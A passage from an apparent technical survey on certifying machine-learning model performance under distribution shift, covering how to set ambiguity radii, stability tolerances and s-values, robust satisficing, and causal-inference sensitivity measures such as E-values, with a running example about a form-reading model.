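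How widely this pattern holds depends on why the distributions differ. The laboratories tried to follow one protocol, and the Pipeline project invited sites where it expected the original findings to hold. Jin and colleagues limit their interpretation to similar settings, in which differences arise from many small accidents. As a counterexample, they mention a study that recruits university students followed by one that recruits only middle-aged participants. Deploying a model often involves a deliberate change like this. If the office adopts a new rule for filling in a field, the measured covariate shift is zero, so the interval does not allow for the changed answers.

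### Earlier deployments and expert judgement

Records of earlier deployments give more direct evidence because they show how far conditions have moved before. Suppose an operator has installed the model in K offices, labelled enough forms in each to measure its distance from the source, and now plans to install it in one more. If the K + 1 offices are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank by distance, so its distance is no larger than the largest earlier one with probability at least K/(K + 1). Using that largest distance as the radius gives 95% confidence with 19 earlier offices and 80% with four.

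The number of offices limits the confidence, so labelling a million forms in each of four offices would still leave it at 80%. This figure assumes that the next office does not differ systematically from these four. The assumption fails if the operator started with the easiest customers, or if the new customer comes from another country. Jin and colleagues' last type of interval similarly assumes that the ratio of conditional to covariate shift in a site's other experiments carries over to a new experiment.

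Where no such records exist, an analyst can ask experts. An office manager, for example, may be able to say that at most 6% of the forms will be handwritten. If nothing else changes, that corresponds to a KL radius of 0.027, and the robust certificate for the running example is 4.4%. This radius is only as reliable as the manager's estimate, and it covers changes the analyst didn't ask about only if they fall within the same KL ball.

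### Calibrating the radius on held-out data

Two papers from October 2026 set the radius with data that played no part in training the model. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from a model that predicts a whole distribution of outcomes, such as the possible durations of a power outage. They use held-out outcomes to find where the model assigns too much or too little probability. They then correct the predicted distribution and reshape the ball around it. Their theorem gives a radius that contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α:

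Δ · ( r_n + √(ln(4/α)/(2m)) )

Here Δ is the range of possible outcomes, r_n bounds the error in a correction learned from n held-out cases, and m is the number of simulated scenarios. For outages of up to 48 hours, 1,000 scenarios and α = 10%, the second term contributes about 2.1 hours. Both terms shrink to zero as n and m grow.

This is a sampling-error radius, even though the method can correct for a shift. The theorem requires independent held-out cases from the target population Q. An operator with such cases can recompute an ordinary certificate, so the advantage of the new method is a better decision without retraining the model.

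In their experiment with real outages, Zhou and colleagues instead scaled the radius each month to reach 90% empirical coverage over the preceding 12 months. They used substation records from Indianapolis for 2014 to 2024, fitted a model to the first three years, and simulated monthly procurement decisions from January 2017 onwards. Over most of the period, their method had lower and more stable regret (the extra cost compared with a planner who knows the outcome) than either a fixed or a regularly retrained model inside an ordinary Wasserstein ball. It also did well on the longest outages.

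A storm next month could be worse than any in the past 12 months and exceed the radius. Zhou and colleagues separate this experiment from their theorem, noting that coverage of a realised loss is useful for tuning but does not show that the ball contains the whole distribution of outcomes. Low regret shows that the decisions were good in the years tested, but it does not provide a certificate for the following year.

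*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) sets a KL radius for a robot that uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. The network represents the situation as an internal state and predicts a distribution over the next state. Hidden factors such as friction make the outcome uncertain, so the robot prepares for the worst distribution in a KL ball around the predicted one. A second condition excludes internal states that look unlike the training data.

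Conformal prediction can set the radius. It is applied to whole trajectories because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other. For each held-out trajectory, the method computes the KL divergence between the state inferred from the actual observations and the predicted state at every step, and keeps the largest value. The radius is a high quantile of these largest values. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with the held-out ones, then with the chosen probability its divergence stays within the radius at every step.

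In a simulated driving task with random disturbances to the car's position, Seo and Bajcsy knew the true dynamics and could calculate which states were unsafe. They used 1,000 held-out trajectories and a 99% target, then repeated the experiment at half and double the calibrated radius.

| KL radius | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated value | 27.1% | 0.1% |
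| Calibrated value | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Double the calibrated value | 0.7% | 73.3% |

The calibrated radius gave by far the best balance, and a radius half or twice as large did much worse. On a real robot arm that served a fried egg from a spatula, the method reduced the failure rate of safety filtering from 44% to 13%. The researchers varied the friction by putting different kinds of tape on the spatula.

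These experiments show that conformal calibration can measure how uncertain a world model is under familiar conditions. Seo and Bajcsy describe the held-out trajectories as in-distribution, and exchangeability requires deployment to resemble them. If the robot handles a spatula more slippery than any in the calibration data, the guarantee no longer applies. The robust controller may also choose actions that seldom occur in the held-out trajectories, which could break exchangeability even if the kitchen stays the same. An analyst who used this radius to allow for a new environment would have to assume that the new environment behaves like the old one, which is the assumption the radius was supposed to relax.

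The table sets out the data and the connecting assumption for each method.

| Method | Data needed | Connecting assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest region (Cauchois and colleagues) | labelled source data | deployment is no harder than the worst source region of size δ that the search can find |
| Detection error probability | a source sample of known size | the shift is too small for that sample to detect reliably |
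| Covariate shift as a guide (Jin and colleagues) | labelled source data and unlabelled deployment inputs | the standardised conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift |
| Earlier deployments | labelled data from many environments | the next environment is exchangeable with the earlier ones |
| Expert range | a range for each feature that may change | the range is right and other changes fit inside the ball |
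| Correction with held-out outcomes (Zhou and colleagues) | labelled cases from the target population, or recent outcomes in the outage study | the next cases follow the same distribution, or the next month resembles the past 12 |
| Conformal calibration on trajectories (Seo and Bajcsy) | held-out trajectories | deployment trajectories are exchangeable with them |

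## How much shift can a certificate tolerate before it fails?

To compute a tolerance, the analyst starts from the worst acceptable performance and finds the smallest shift that would bring performance to that level. This lets the analyst postpone the assumption about deployment that every method of estimating a radius needs.

### The nearest distribution that fails

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this quantity the stability of a system. Let R be the cost of a case, such as its loss, and let y be the limit on the average cost. Stability is then the tolerance in KL divergence:

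I_y(P) = inf { KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[R] ≥ y }

The Donsker–Varadhan formula again reduces the search to one number. Applied to λR for any λ ≥ 0, it gives

λ · E_Q[R] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(λR)]

If Q reaches the limit, the left-hand side is at least λy, so KL(Q‖P) is at least λy − log E_P[exp(λR)]. Every λ gives a valid lower bound, and the largest one is the dual:

I_y(P) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { λy − log E_P[exp(λR)] }

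The exponential tilt of P, which weights each case in proportion to exp(λR), attains this bound when its average cost is exactly y. The nearest failing distribution therefore has the same form as the worst distribution in a KL ball. (The λ here is the reciprocal of the λ in the formula for the ball.)

For an error rate of 1% and a limit of 5%, the best λ is 1.65. At this value, the tilt weights an error 5.2 times as heavily as a success, and the stability is 0.0413 nats.

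### Five scales for one limit

For error rates, the tolerance is also simple to calculate on other scales. The table gives the tolerance for a 5% limit, first from the observed error rate of 1% and then from its 95% upper bound of 1.18%. With 95% confidence, the true tolerance is at least the second value. The contamination fraction is the share of deployment cases that may come from an arbitrary distribution. The last column gives the size of one particular shift, in which an office's share of handwritten forms rises from 2% to 8%.

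| Scale | Tolerance at error rate p | From p = 1% | From p = 1.18% | Office with 8% handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 − p | 0.0400 | 0.0382 | 0.0600 |
| Contamination fraction | (0.05 − p)/(1 − p) | 0.0404 | 0.0387 | 0.0612 |
| Density ratio | 0.05/p | 5 | 4.24 | 4 |
| Chi-squared, f(t) = (t − 1)² | (0.05 − p)²/(p(1 − p)) | 0.162 | 0.125 | 0.184 |
| KL (nats) | two-outcome formula | 0.0413 | 0.0347 | 0.0528 |

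The model misreads half of the handwritten forms, so its error rate in this office is 4%, which is within the limit. The shift still exceeds the tolerance on four of the five scales, which shows that a shift can exceed the tolerance without being harmful. Only the density ratio certifies the office, because no kind of form becomes more than 4 times as frequent and 4 × 1.18% is 4.7%. A shift below the tolerance on any one scale is safe, so an analyst who knows its size on several scales needs only one of them to certify it.

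### Scales that rank models differently

For error rates, every tolerance in the table falls as p rises, so all five scales rank any two models in the same order. With graded losses, the scales can rank models differently. Suppose the limit on the mean loss is 0.05 and the largest possible loss is 1. Model A has a loss of 1 on 1% of cases, such as misread payment amounts, and no loss on the rest, so its mean loss is 0.01. Model B has a loss of 0.1 on 20% of cases, such as misspelled street names, and no loss on the rest, so its mean loss is 0.02.

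| Scale | Tolerance of model A | Tolerance of model B | More tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.040 | 0.030 | A |
| Contamination fraction | 0.040 | 0.031 | A |
| Density ratio | 5 | 2.5 | A |
| Chi-squared | 0.162 | 0.563 | B |
| KL (nats) | 0.041 | 0.223 | B |

Under reweighting, model B reaches the limit only when its slight errors rise from 20% to 50% of all cases. That moves 30% of the probability, which is a large change in nats, but it makes no case more than 2.5 times as frequent. Model A fails when a rare kind of case becomes five times as frequent, which moves only 4% of the probability. Under total variation and contamination, new cases can have a loss of 1 regardless of the model's past losses, so the model with the lower mean loss tolerates more shift.

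The choice of scale therefore affects which model an operator should buy. If no kind of case more than triples in frequency, model A's mean loss stays at or below 0.03, while model B's could reach 0.06. If the operator instead assumes that the shift stays within a KL radius of 0.1, only model B passes.

### Why a large tolerance is hard to estimate

The plug-in estimator replaces P with the sample in the dual formula and finds the best λ by binary search. This works well for error rates, where the Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for the sampling error. Losses without an upper limit, such as delays, are harder to handle.

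Suppose a delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute. Its stability at a limit of y minutes is y − 1 − ln y, and the best λ is 1 − 1/y. The estimator averages exp(λR) over the sample. For limits of two minutes or more, this average has infinite variance, because a few very long delays dominate it and the sample may contain none of them.

Namkoong and colleagues prove a general version for costs whose tails fall off roughly like exp(−σt). Up to logarithmic factors, the error of the best possible estimator shrinks at the rate

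n^(−min(1/2, α/(σy)))

where α, a number between ½ and 1, describes the shape of the tail. With α close to 1, a limit at σy = 5 gives a rate of about n^(−1/5), so halving the error takes about 32 times as much data instead of 4 times. To show that no estimator can do better, they construct two distributions that differ only in the far tail. A sample of size n cannot reliably distinguish them, yet their stabilities differ. If σ is unknown as well, the error can shrink no faster than 1/log n, and going from 10,000 cases to a million removes only about a third of it. Evidence that a system could survive a very large deterioration is thus the hardest kind to obtain.

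A shift tolerance computed for the average cost also may not hold for extreme costs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that an extreme quantile can move arbitrarily far even when the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance are both arbitrarily small. In its construction, a tiny share of the exponential delays becomes much longer. If 2 delays in a million grow by 23.8 minutes, the one-in-a-million delay rises from 13.8 minutes to at least 23.8. The KL divergence is at most 0.00003, smaller than the sampling-error radius in the running example.

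### Tests on queues and health surveys

Namkoong and colleagues tried the measure on two problems. In the first, a server handles three types of job, and the cost of a job grows with the square of the time it spends in the system. They compared a simple index rule derived for congested queues, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and first-in-first-out service, using 100,000 simulated runs for each. In the second, classifiers use 396 survey features to predict whether a low-income person in the United States visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. They trained the classifiers on data from 2015 and tested them on later years.

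| System | Average under P | Limit | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index rule | cost 1,904 | 3,721 | 0.236 |
| Neural network | cost 1,869 | 3,721 | 0.225 |
| First in, first out | cost 2,337 | 3,721 | 0.108 |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% error | 44.1% | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 15.3% error | 44.1% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% error | 44.1% | 0.965 |

In both problems, the system with the best average is not the most stable. When the researchers simulated five shifts in the queue, including a sudden surge of arrivals and a gradual slowdown of the server, the index rule held up better than the neural network. In the health data, LightGBM deteriorated substantially after 2015 while the other two classifiers stayed steady. LightGBM relied too much on the number of home visits by health professionals, and the distribution of that number changed.

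The results support using stability to detect a fragile model among models with similar test errors, but they give less support for relying on the size of the stability values. Random forest's stability, measured in nats, is much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, yet in later years random forest performed about as well as logistic regression. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

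The health-data analysis already restricted the shift: it allowed only the distribution of a few core variables, such as Medicaid enrolment and employment, to change and held the distribution of everything else fixed given those variables. R is then the error rate at given values of the core variables, which another machine-learning model has to estimate. The same kind of restriction raises the tolerance for the scanned forms from 0.041 to 0.084 nats. If only the mix of handwritten and printed forms can change, the handwritten share has to reach 10% before the error rate reaches 5%.

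### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the same idea to scientific findings. They ask how far a population must change before an estimated effect disappears, and they convert the KL divergence to a scale from 0 to 1:

s = sup { exp(−KL(Q‖P)) : θ(Q) = 0 }

θ is the statistic of interest, such as the average effect of a treatment. A value of s near 1 means a tiny shift can reduce the effect to zero, and 0 means no reweighting can. If θ is the mean of a variable Z, the dual is s = inf over λ of E_P[exp(λZ)]. For a Gaussian variable whose mean is half a standard deviation above zero, s is 0.88.

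A directional s-value allows only the distribution of a chosen variable E to change. For a mean, it replaces Z in the dual with the average of Z given E. Gupta and Rothenhäusler use it to find out which variables an analyst should measure in a new population. Their example is a randomised trial with 722 participants, in which an American employment programme raised average earnings by $820. Shifts in age, education or earlier earnings alone could reverse the sign of this effect. The sign did differ within the trial, where the estimated effect was $1,637 in one subset of participants and −$848 in the rest. Reweighting one group to match the other's averages on these three variables brought its estimate closer to the other group's effect.

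An s-value of 0 can also mislead. Anscombe's quartet is a set of four small data sets with nearly the same regression slope and p-value. Their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0, so the slope appears perfectly stable in the last two. But in the fourth, ten of the eleven points share one horizontal position, so the slope depends entirely on the remaining point. No reweighting makes the slope zero, because that point lies above all the others, but adding a single point elsewhere could. Similarly, the Colored MNIST classifier has an infinite KL tolerance but fails when the colours are swapped.

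Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating s-values above 0.6, which correspond to a tolerance below 0.51 nats, as a sign of instability. The model in the running example has an s-value of 0.96, so it fails by a wide margin. With a source error of 1%, it would pass only if the error limit were above about 22%. All three health classifiers, including LightGBM, pass, but their limit is 44%. Gupta and Rothenhäusler base the cut-off on their experience and say that it should generally depend on the shift the analyst expects, so choosing it again requires a judgement about deployment.

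### Reweighting and corruption in one measure

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, extend stability to shifts that alter the cases themselves. Each source case may move to a new position and also receive a new weight w. The cost of changing a case is

θ₁ · w · (squared distance moved) + θ₂ · (any increase in φ(w) above its original value)

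where φ(w) = w log w − w + 1 for the KL version. The weights must still average one, and labels cannot change. Stability is the smallest average cost that brings the loss to the limit. If θ₁ is infinite, no case can move, and the measure reduces to KL stability. If θ₂ is infinite, only the positions can change.

The amount of shift a certificate tolerates depends on how θ₁ and θ₂ weight moving cases and reweighting them. The paper's experiments include the setting θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.25. With these weights, for the model with 10% of its cases 0.1 cm of stroke width from the decision boundary, the smallest shift that produces 5% error moves 4% of all cases across the boundary. Its size is 0.04 × 0.1² = 0.0004. If the analyst measures stroke width in millimetres, the same move has size 0.04. Reweighting the existing errors is then the smaller shift, at 0.25 × 0.0413 = 0.0103. The change of units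 makes the model appear 26 times as stable.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict income, public health insurance and deaths from COVID-19. Which training method did best also depended on how much moving cases and reweighting them each counted toward the size of a shift. Adversarial training, which prepares a model for altered inputs, gave the most stable networks when moving cases counted for little. Tilted training, which gives more weight to cases with high loss, did better when reweighting counted for little. On the income task, both methods gave more stable networks than ordinary training.

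The measure can also allow only one feature to change, which shows where a model is vulnerable. The income models were sensitive to the indicator for American Indians. The neural network's accuracy was 82% overall and 72% for the racial group with the worst results. Adversarial training on that one indicator improved the worst group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all racial features did.

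### Limiting how fast the loss grows

A tolerance locates the point of failure but gives no bound on performance beyond it. Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced, provides a bound at every distance. The user chooses a target τ, at or above the mean loss on the source, and looks for the smallest k such that

E_Q[loss] ≤ τ + k · D(Q, P) for every Q

The slope k is the fragility of the model. For KL divergence, Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, show that k is the smallest λ for which λ log E_P[exp(loss/λ)] ≤ τ. With a source error of 1.18% and a target of 2.5%, the fragility is 0.72, so the deployment error is at most

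2.5% + 0.72 · KL(Q‖P)

with 95% confidence. This line reaches the 5% limit at 0.0345 nats, just short of the exact tolerance of 0.0347. In the office with 20% handwritten forms, the KL divergence is 0.298 and the line gives a bound of 24%. A KL ball of that radius gives 17%, and the actual error is 10%.

Yan and colleagues present the wider coverage as an advantage over ambiguity sets, which guarantee nothing about a Q outside the set. The difference is smaller than it appears, because in the dual formula for a KL ball, each fixed λ already gives a straight-line bound that holds at every distance. The line is determined by a target in robust satisficing and by a radius in the ball formulation. The two approaches are also connected in how solutions are computed. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026), which studies how a seller should set prices, solves the target-based problem by searching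 over Wasserstein distances. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026), which considers shifts in the mix of labels, finds the fragility by solving one equation for the multiplier of the KL term.

Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, analyse the Wasserstein version and prove that the fragility never exceeds the loss's Lipschitz constant. They also derive a bound on the deployment loss, but it contains the term k · W(P, Q), so computing it still requires a value for the size of the shift.

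Li, Xu and Zhan also argue that a target is easier to tune than a radius. In a simulated regression problem with a shift, the best target and the best radius gave similar errors. With settings up to 15% away from the best, the mean squared error rose as high as 0.30 for the radius but stayed around 0.125 for the target. However, they show that every target in this type of problem corresponds to a radius that produces the same model, so a 15% change in the target simply changes the model less than a 15% change in the radius. They also found the best settings by measuring errors after the shift. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites earlier studies in which target-based models generally outperformed radius-based ones when both were set by cross-validation, but cross-validation tunes a model to the source.

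### Is a tolerance easier to interpret than a radius?

Namkoong and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, consider a limit on error easier to set than a radius. It is easier to set, but the tolerated shift is still given in nats, here 0.0347, and the operator has to decide whether that is a large shift.

The operator needs only the models' order to choose between them, although that order can depend on the scale. Deciding whether to deploy a model also requires an estimate of the shift. The office manager's limit of 6% handwritten forms corresponds to 0.027 nats, which is below the tolerance, so the model passes. It also passed with the robust certificate at that radius. The two calculations always agree for a given divergence and source bound, and both depend on the manager's estimate.

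Other scales make the output easier to discuss. A manager may have a view on whether any kind of form will become more than 4.2 times as frequent, or whether more than 3.9% of forms will be of a kind nobody has tested. A radius on the same scale would be just as easy to understand, so this advantage comes from the scale, not from starting with a limit.

Namkoong and colleagues compare stability to sensitivity analysis in causal inference, which measures how strong an unobserved cause would have to be to overturn a finding. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer gained credibility because an alternative explanation, such as an unrecorded hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong effect. That argument relied on knowing what strength was realistic. Judging a tolerance in nats would similarly require a record of how large earlier shifts were in nats.

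## What do sensitivity parameters from causal inference add?

The argument about smoking and hormones goes back to a dispute of the 1950s, when study after study found more lung cancer among smokers. Fisher, in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), complained that the later research had mostly repeated the same kind of observation. As Jin, Ren and Zhou summarise it in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022), his alternative explanation was that a genetic factor might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder, and the distortion it causes confounding. More observations of the same kind cannot remove confounding, just as more source data cannot reveal a deployment shift.

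Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009). Instead of trying to prove that no such factor exists, they worked out how strong it would have to be. Suppose smoking has no effect, a share g of smokers and a share h of non-smokers carry a harmful gene, and carriers develop cancer at rate A and others at a lower rate B. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' risk is then

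RR = (gA + (1 − g)B) / (hA + (1 − h)B)

Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, proves the key step by noting that a fraction of this form lies between gA/hA and (1 − g)B/(1 − h)B. If the gene is more common among smokers than among nonsmokers, g/h is the larger of the two, so RR is at most g/h. Smokers had about nine times the risk, so to explain this the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among them. Nobody knew of a gene or hormone so closely tied to smoking.

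### The E-value

Cornfield's calculation assumes a single hidden cause that is either present or absent. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, remove this restriction and add a second number. Let a be the largest ratio by which any category of the hidden cause is more common among the exposed than among the unexposed. Let b be the largest ratio between the risks in any two categories, among people with the same exposure. Then

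true risk ratio ≥ observed risk ratio ÷ [ab/(a + b − 1)]

For confounding to explain the whole association, the term in square brackets must be at least as large as the observed risk ratio RR. Setting a = b and solving the quadratic equation gives

RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

VanderWeele and Ding later named this quantity the E-value. At least one of the two ratios must reach it for a confounder to explain the whole association. For a ninefold risk the E-value is 17.5, and a gene nine times as common among smokers could explain that risk only if non-carriers never developed lung cancer.

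The words "without assumptions" in the title apply only to the inequality. Ding and VanderWeele point out that claiming a and b lie below certain values is an assumption.

### A hidden feature in the running example

The bound also applies to a machine-learning model if we replace smoking with deployment and cancer with an error. The following calculation applies Ding and VanderWeele's formula to the running example and is not a result from their paper.

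Suppose some forms have faded ink, which nobody recorded. Faded forms make up a share s of the source and become a times as common in deployment. The model's error rate is b times as high on faded forms as on the others, and neither rate changes between source and deployment. The error rate then rises by the factor

(1 + a·s·(b − 1)) / (1 + s·(b − 1))

This factor grows with s. The share of faded forms in deployment, a·s, cannot exceed 100%, so s is at most 1/a. Setting s = 1/a gives the factor's largest value, ab/(a + b − 1), which is the Ding–VanderWeele factor.

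An error rate of 1% must rise fivefold to reach the 5% limit, which requires two equal ratios of about 9.5. Starting from the 95% upper bound of 1.18%, the equal ratios would need to be about 7.9. The table gives some unequal combinations.

| Faded forms become more common by a factor of | Error ratio needed to reach 5%, from 1% | From 1.18% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | no finite ratio is enough | 22.2 |
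| 6 | 25 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 9 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 5.1 |

This approach adds the second ratio to a cap on the density ratio. If no kind of form becomes more than 10 times as common, the cap alone gives a robust certificate of 11.8%. If the operator can also assume that error rates differ by a factor of at most 5 between faded and other forms, the certificate falls to 4.2% and meets the requirement. As b grows without limit, the Ding–VanderWeele factor approaches a, the factor for the cap alone.

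The threshold of 9.5 can be too low or too high. It describes an extreme case in which 10.6% of the source forms and all the deployment forms are faded. If at most 20% of the deployment forms can be faded, a prevalence ratio of 9.5 must be paired with an error ratio of about 43 to raise the error fivefold. But a and b describe all the hidden changes combined, so individual features can have smaller ratios. Two independent features whose effects on the error rate multiply need ratios of only about 3.9 each to produce the same increase.

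Some hidden variable always satisfies the assumption that error rates stay fixed once the feature is known, but the calculation is informative only if someone has grounds for limiting a and b for a real feature. For the forms, the hidden variable could be "the model will misread this form". The error ratio is then infinite and the prevalence ratio equals the rise in the error rate, so the calculation only restates the question. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, repeat a similar observation for confounding, where the hidden variable can be the outcomes themselves.

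### Bounding the odds of treatment

Other sensitivity models limit how strongly the hidden cause affects treatment but let it affect the outcome in any way. Paul Rosenbaum's model, from 1987, compares two people with the same recorded characteristics x and different hidden characteristics u and u′. Their odds of receiving the treatment, meaning the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment, may differ by a factor of at most Γ:

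1/Γ ≤ odds(treatment | x, u) / odds(treatment | x, u′) ≤ Γ

*Evaluating the Effect of Appropriate Complementary Feeding Practices on Child Growth* applies this model to matched children in Malawi, some of whom received suitable foods alongside breast milk. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding, so the two children in a matched pair were equally likely to receive these foods. At Γ = 1.2, the probability for one of them can be as high as 1.2/2.2, or 55%. The apparent benefit became doubtful at a Γ between 1.1 and 1.2 for stunting, between 1.5 and 1.6 for underweight, and between 1.7 and 1.8 for wasting. A hidden difference that changed the chances within a pair from 50:50 to 55:45 could therefore account for the stunting result.

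Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model, from 2006, compares a person's odds with the average for everyone who has the same recorded characteristics:

1/Γ ≤ odds(treatment | x, u) / odds(treatment | x) ≤ Γ

If half of the people with characteristics x receive the treatment, Tan's model with Γ = 2 allows individual treatment probabilities from 33% to 67%. The odds of two such people can therefore differ by a factor of 4, whereas Rosenbaum's model with the same Γ limits that factor to 2. Any distribution that satisfies Rosenbaum's condition also satisfies Tan's for the same Γ.

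### Missing outcomes as a shifted distribution

In causal inference, each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, but the data contain only one. To estimate how untreated people would have fared with the treatment, an analyst has to rely on the people who received it. The treated group therefore acts as the source population and the untreated group as the target.

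Jin, Ren and Candès prove that Tan's condition limits the shift between the treated and untreated groups' outcomes under treatment. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the density ratio between the two distributions lies between 1/Γ and Γ. Bertsimas, Imai and Li (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data*, write the same model as an ambiguity set containing every reweighting of the observed outcomes with weights that average one and lie between 1/Γ and Γ.

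For an error rate p, the worst case in this set is the smaller of Γp and 1 − (1 − p)/Γ. When errors are rare, Γp is smaller, so the result is the same as for a density-ratio ball. The more useful difference is that the limit applies only among people with the same recorded characteristics, while the shift in those characteristics can be measured from the data. A large shift in recorded characteristics therefore need not enlarge the ambiguity set, whereas an f-divergence ball around the whole distribution would need a large radius to contain that shift.

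In the earlier office example, unlabelled forms show a handwritten share of 4% instead of 2%. The operator adjusts for that change and uses Γ only for the chance of an error on each type of form. The model misreads half of the handwritten forms in the source, so at Γ = 2 it misreads at most 75% of them in the office, and the overall error is at most 3% before any allowance for sampling error. No value of Γ raises the bound above 4%, because reweighting cannot create errors on printed forms. A new typeface that the model cannot read would therefore push the error above this limit.

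A limit on every individual's odds can be too strict. Jin, Ren and Zhou give the example of a hidden trait U with a standard normal distribution and odds of treatment equal to exp(δU). A few people have extreme values of U, so no finite Γ covers everyone. Their f-sensitivity model limits the average departure instead. Let OR(x, U) be the odds of treatment given x alone, divided by the odds given x and U. For each x, the model requires

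E[ f(OR(x, U)) | x, treated ] ≤ ρ

and the same for 1/OR among the untreated, where f is a function that defines an f-divergence. By the data-processing inequality, the missing outcomes then lie within an f-divergence of ρ of the observed ones, for people with the same x. In the example with δ = 1 and f(t) = t ln t, the average is about 0.41. (The paper gives 0.2, apparently because of a missing factor of 2.) This condition suits confounding that is severe for a small group and negligible for everyone else, but an analyst may find an average over hidden traits harder to judge than a limit on the odds.

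### Prediction intervals indexed by Γ

Jin, Ren and Candès combine the marginal model with conformal prediction to obtain intervals for a single person's treatment effect. To predict a treated person's outcome without treatment, they score the outcomes of untreated people. The true weight of each score is unknown, so they assume the worst case, in which scores below a candidate threshold get their smallest permitted weights and scores above it get their largest. They raise the threshold until the scores below it hold, say, 90% of the total weight. Subtracting the resulting interval from the person's observed outcome gives an interval for the treatment effect.

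When everyone has the same probability of treatment given their recorded characteristics and the target coverage is 95%, the threshold rises from the 95% quantile of the scores to about the 98.7% quantile at Γ = 2. This is somewhat cautious, because the calculation doesn't require the weights to average one. A second version of the method effectively adds that requirement, and uses only the 97.5% quantile before its allowance for sampling error. Both versions keep the stated coverage if the true confounding is at most Γ and the analyst knows the probability of treatment given the recorded characteristics. If that probability is estimated, coverage can fall slightly short.

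This gives one certificate for each Γ. A person's Γ-value is the smallest Γ at which their interval reaches zero, and it is a tolerance in the same sense as a model's. Because the intervals only widen as Γ increases, an analyst can try every Γ and report where the conclusion fails without correcting for multiple tests.

Jin, Ren and Candès computed Γ-values for students in a study of a programme meant to change their mindset about learning. At 90% confidence, 20% of the students had a Γ-value above 1.05, and 7.2% had one above 2. If confounding is at most 2, the probability that a randomly chosen student has a Γ-value above 2 without having benefited is at most 10%. Since only 7.2% of the students are above 2, this guarantee alone does not exclude the possibility that none of those students benefited. It is therefore weaker than Jin, Ren and Candès suggest when they describe the highest values,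 around 5, as strong evidence that the programme helped those students. They leave conclusions about selected groups of people to a companion paper. A similar problem would arise for an operator who certified many models and deployed only those with the highest tolerances.

### The dispute over E-values

The data contain no evidence about an unrecorded variable. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) reports advice to choose the hidden variable, and any simplifying assumptions about it, based on what subject experts consider plausible. The E-value seems to make this step easier because it needs only the estimate, but its critics object to this lack of other input.

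In 2019, John Ioannidis, Yuan Jin Tan and Manuel Blum argued that the E-value adds no information to an effect estimate because it is just an increasing function of that estimate. They also argued that no general rule determines how large an E-value is reassuring, that calculating it automatically gives researchers an excuse not to think about confounding, and that other biases can undermine a result even when its E-value is high. Sander Greenland argued against using E-values to judge whether residual confounding could explain an association, since that judgement needs background knowledge that the E-value leaves out. Tyler VanderWeele and his colleagues replied that the E-value puts the estimate on a scale that researchers can compare with what they know about real confounders, and that researchers should always interpret it in context.

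An example from Leppälä shows how much the context matters. Studies link formula feeding to type 2 diabetes in later life, with an odds ratio of 1.63 compared with breastfeeding. Diabetes in the mother is a possible confounder and has an odds ratio of 3.4 with diabetes in the child. According to one bound, it could explain the association if mothers who did not breastfeed had at least 1.35 times the diabetes risk of those who did. The published estimate of this ratio is 1.36, so confounding looks possible. But the bound is close to attainable only if about 73% of the breastfeeding mothers have diabetes. If at most 30% do, which is more realistic, the odds ratio between not breastfeeding and diabetes in the mother is at most 1.63, and it would have to be at least 5.7 to explain the whole association. Three of the seven studies also measured parental diabetes and other variables, and adjusting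 for them hardly changed the result.

In this case, more knowledge made the finding look stronger, which supports the defence that these bounds are cautious. It also supports Greenland, because the bound alone suggested the wrong conclusion. Assigning probabilities to the strength of confounding also requires judgement. *The impossible confounder* examines an estimate that vaccinated people had 0.08 times the COVID-19 risk of others. It found a 3.9% probability that a confounder could explain the estimate, if the confounder could be up to 20 times as common among the vaccinated and could cut the risk to as little as a thousandth. Choosing narrower ranges for these two values lowered the probability.

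Most of these objections also apply to model certificates. Every model with a 1% error rate and a 5% limit gets the same hidden-feature threshold of 9.5 and the same KL and total-variation tolerances, whether it reads forms or diagnoses skin conditions. Evaluation software could print all of these numbers without anyone considering what might change in deployment. The objection about other biases applies too, because the hidden-feature threshold covers changes in how common a hidden feature is but not changes in how often the model errs when the feature is present.

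### Benchmarks and breakdown frontiers

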